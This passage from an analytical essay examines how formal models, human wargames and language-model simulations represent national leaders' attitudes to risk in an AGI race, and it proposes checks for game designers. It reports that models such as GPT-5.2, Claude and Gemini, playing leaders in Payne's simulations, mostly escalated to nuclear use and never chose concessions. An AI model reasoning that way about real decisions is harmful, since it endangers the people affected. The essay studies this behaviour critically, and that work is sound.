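[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F,

where C is the return in each round when both are careful and F is the return from accelerating alone. With the same A, B and x, and a fixed cost of 10, the second bracket is 6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, careful development needs to return only 0.67 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50 per cent, it needs to return 6 more. A belief that AGI is close can therefore end restraint without any change in a leader's temperament.

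Neither version allows a country to attack its rival. The countries also start out identical, so there is no frontrunner or laggard. The model is useful for studying whether states would agree to slow down, but it cannot show whether the state that is behind would use force.

### Root's sabotage games

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models a contest in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. His first game is another prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but sabotage is each country's dominant strategy. He then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that AGI might supply, and finds that each makes the contest less stable. Conditions for cooperation can appear once he includes cumulative dangers such as misuse, the spread of AGI to others, and AI that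 pursues goals its makers did not intend.

In the first game, a leader's attitude to risk makes no difference if the result of each pair of choices is certain. Sabotage then leaves a country better off whatever its rival does, so a cautious leader and a gambler both choose it. If sabotage can fail or bring retaliation, as in the earlier cyberattack example, a cautious leader may prefer to do nothing even though sabotage has the better average result. Attitude to risk matters even more for a preemptive strike, which could end in anything from an easy victory to a nuclear war. Assigning a single value to that range of outcomes requires an assumption about the leader's attitude to risk.

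### Tan's race to deploy

The economist David Tan states his assumption openly. In the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the players are two "risk-neutral sovereign agents" who each decide when to deploy AGI. Waiting leaves more time for safety research, which raises π, the probability that the AGI is safe. Deploying costs I. Safe AGI is worth V, of which the country that comes second receives a share S. Unsafe AGI causes a catastrophe that costs each country D. The average payoffs are:

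- for the country that deploys first, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I;
- for the other country, SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares going first with going second. Suppose π is 0.6, V is 50, D is 90, I is 6 and the loser gets nothing. Going first is worth −12 and going second is worth −36. A risk-neutral leader deploys, despite expecting to end up worse off than if AGI had never been built. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 10 to 70, and doubling D would extend it to 130.

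Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state avoids the catastrophe by not striking, so the prospect of a worse war makes it less willing to strike.

His result depends on each country being sure that its rival will deploy if it waits. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability r, and that otherwise neither country deploys and both stay at 0. Waiting is worth −36r, so a risk-neutral leader deploys only if r is above one third. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, r must be above two thirds, so a worse catastrophe does deter leaders as long as they think the rival might also hold back.

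A leader's attitude to risk also affects the decision to deploy. If we add 96 to every outcome in the first version, so that the worst one scores 0, a risk-averse leader with square-root utility deploys only if r is above about 92 per cent, while a risk-seeking leader with squared utility deploys even if the rival never will.

Tan could reasonably reply that he is describing a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. He makes this distinction when he compares his work with that of Abraham and colleagues, in which the countries have not yet started racing. But a leader who takes the rival's acceleration for granted may be mistaken, and the mistake cannot be detected from the model.

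Tan's result depends just as much on the assumption that the winner takes everything. If second place brought 40 per cent of the prize, no country would rush to deploy until V reached 50, rather than 10 when the winner takes everything. Fearon's doubts about whether AGI would let one nuclear power control another are therefore also reasons to doubt Tan's result.

In Tan's model, a leader might also race out of fear of catastrophe, and observers could easily mistake that leader for a gambler. If a leader thinks the rival's AGI is more likely than their own to be unsafe, going first has an extra value equal to D multiplied by the difference in the probability of safety. With D at 90 and a difference of 10 percentage points, that extra value is 9, which is more than the whole cost of deploying.

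### People playing officials

Exercise designers do not have to assume any attitude to risk, because the players bring their own, but the players' attitudes may not resemble those of a head of government.

RAND's Day After AGI exercises ask a group to advise the president on a future crisis. Each exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, chosen for their careers and knowledge, according to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In the four runs it describes, participants did "light roleplay" as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Participants therefore recommended a course of action without having to order it, and nobody played a Chinese leader who could respond.

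Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, summarise six runs of a scenario closer to an AI race. Participants learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have achieved it. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage more seriously considered options that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Participants most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

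These disagreements were mainly about what AGI would do. Two equally cautious participants could have given opposite advice, one to avoid Chinese dominance and the other to avoid a global catastrophe. The four runs that Smith and colleagues describe had a similar result. They began with a huge cyberattack from an unknown source, and participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI that nobody controlled.

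Smith and colleagues designed the series to find out what information, capabilities and plans officials would want in a crisis. They are waiting until there are enough runs to look for trends across them, so the published findings don't include the rate at which players attacked, sabotaged or made deals. A rate from so few runs would mean little anyway. Even if players had recommended no attacks in six independent runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 39 per cent. RAND has since run larger sets of exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, but the scenario was a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus.

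Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have been developing since 2019, comes closer to representing the laggard's choice because players act as government leaders and company executives. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that governments that saw themselves as falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the frontrunner from deploying "radically transformative AI". They said this concern had grown over time.

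This is some evidence that people playing a desperate side that has fallen behind will act as the theory of preventive war predicts. But "sometimes" could mean one game in three or one in twenty. The developers also drew partly on the impressions of the people who ran the games, who would probably remember a war better than an uneventful truce. Similarly, *AI 2027* does not report how many of the tabletop exercises behind it ended in war, sabotage or a deal.

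### Playing without anything to lose

RAND's Rich Girven values the exercises as a record of how people reason, and sometimes hesitate, when technology changes faster than they can understand it. The exercises can show which arguments persuade experienced officials, but they are weaker evidence of how much risk those officials would accept, because no participant can lose an election, a war or a family member as a result.

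Exercises probably make players bolder than the leaders they represent. Suppose the real leader of a state that is falling behind in technology values victory at 100, decline at 40 and a lost war at −50. With a 35 per cent chance of victory, war has an expected value of only 2.5, so a risk-neutral leader accepts decline. A player who wants to win the game may count decline and a lost war equally as losing. If both score 0, any chance of victory is worth taking. The player will appear risk-seeking, although the scoring alone explains the choice. Players may also attack because it makes the exercise more interesting.

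But a lack of stakes doesn't always make people reckless. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of American wargames from the Cold War and found that the senior officials and officers who played were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Perhaps they carried their real fears into the game, or did not want colleagues to see them start a nuclear war. A career official in a two-hour exercise may also recommend whatever sounds responsible. Exercises could therefore overstate or understate leaders' willingness to take risks, and the experiments on real politicians don't show which, because their participants had little to lose either.

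### Language models as stand-ins for leaders

Researchers can run far more games if language models play the leaders. In the most detailed study of this kind, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a simulated accident replaced the chosen action with a more violent one.

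At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices. No model selected any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

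Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Its median peak score rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because each deadline was part of a particular story.

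A deadline that makes defeat final creates the scoring problem just described. If surrender and destruction both count as losing, a last-minute nuclear strike has no downside within the game, and a risk-neutral player would launch it. Such a strike therefore doesn't show that leaders gamble when time is running out.

Some of the models' behaviour also came from their instructions. Payne gave one of the two states a leader with a risk-tolerant style and described that leader as unpredictable. Gemini's remarks about using its unpredictable reputation as a tool partly repeated these instructions. Payne's games about a rising and a declining power have the same weakness. He reports that the models reasoned about closing windows of opportunity in every game, and counts this as support for power-transition theory. But one of Claude's explanations cites the scenario's statement that the opportunity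 might not come again, and repeating a premise from the instructions does not provide independent evidence for it.

When language models play national leaders, the choice of model can also affect how much risk the simulated leaders accept. In a crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same crisis, Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack and finished in 16 turns. The games don't show which of these models, if any, resembles a particular president.

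Other comparisons of AI and human decisions give conflicting results. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a simulated crisis over Taiwan in which an AI version of the National Security Council leaned towards de-escalation, while the human version set red lines. The AI also ignored some questions. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The differences may come from the models, the instructions or the scenarios, so analysts can't yet identify a bias and correct for it.

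Payne suggests that the models may have been ready to use nuclear weapons because they lack the human fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also suggests that people might behave the same way under enough pressure, and that no real crisis has yet put them under that much pressure. The absence of concessions is easier to judge, because Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions to end the Cuban crisis and no model made any in 21 games.

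An AI player can also behave too rationally to represent a leader well. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), on a wargame about defending the Arctic, finds that AI can produce highly rationalised behaviour that underrepresents leaders' psychology, their regimes' incentives and political volatility. A designer could add these features to the AI's instructions, but the result would then depend on how the designer described them.

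More runs do not solve this problem. An essay in War on the Rocks points out that large numbers of runs precisely measure a particular model. If a model attacks in 60 per cent of 300 runs, its true rate under those instructions is probably within about six percentage points of that figure. The number of runs does not show how close that figure is to the chance that Xi Jinping would attack.

The Heritage Foundation used a language model to extend Azure Dragon, a tabletop exercise about a war over Taiwan. The exercise suggested that a conventional war could lead to a limited nuclear one, and the simulation results were consistent with that idea. But the researchers had trained the model on data from the exercise and built their theory into its instructions, so these results add little evidence. The simulations could still help show what else the theory implies.

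Payne considers AI simulation useful only if researchers calibrate it against what they know about human reasoning, but they have very few nuclear crises to draw on.

### Checks a designer can make

The easiest check is to vary the leader's attitude to risk and report where the decision changes. In the racing example, suppose the leader's utility is the payoff raised to some power, where 1 means risk neutrality and lower powers mean more risk aversion. The leader races if the power is above about 0.64 and holds back if it is lower. A leader therefore need not be risk-seeking to race, but a fairly cautious one would refuse. In an exercise, the designer can give several groups the same crisis and change only the leader's brief.

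Designers should also state the reference point from which leaders measure gains and losses. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a leader who treats the payoff of 50 from mutual restraint as normal sees the race as a possible gain of 50 against possible losses of 30 and 50, and so holds back. A leader who expects the full 100 sees restraint as a certain loss of 50, and so races. Telling players at the start of an exercise that their country must win moves them towards expecting the full 100.

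Comparing results with history can catch the worst errors. If real nuclear crises led to nuclear use 95 per cent of the time, as Payne's games did, there would be only a one in 400 chance that both the Cuban crisis of 1962 and the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969 would end without it. The rates in his games therefore can't be read as forecasts, though the gap doesn't prove the games useless, because they were probably harsher than most real crises. Similarly, anyone whose model or game has declining states nearly always attack should explain why at least 11 of the 18 declining powers that MacDonald and Parent studied retrenched instead.

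Finally, designers should publish the runs that ended differently from the rest. Payne put his code and full results online, so readers can find the one game without nuclear use, in which GPT-5.2 played itself. Abraham and colleagues do something similar for a formal model by giving the conditions for restraint as well as for a race. Designers of human exercises could release a short table showing how each game ended, who played each leader and what that player was told. If five of 25 games ended in war and the same person had played China's leader in four of those five, the result might depend mostly on that player.
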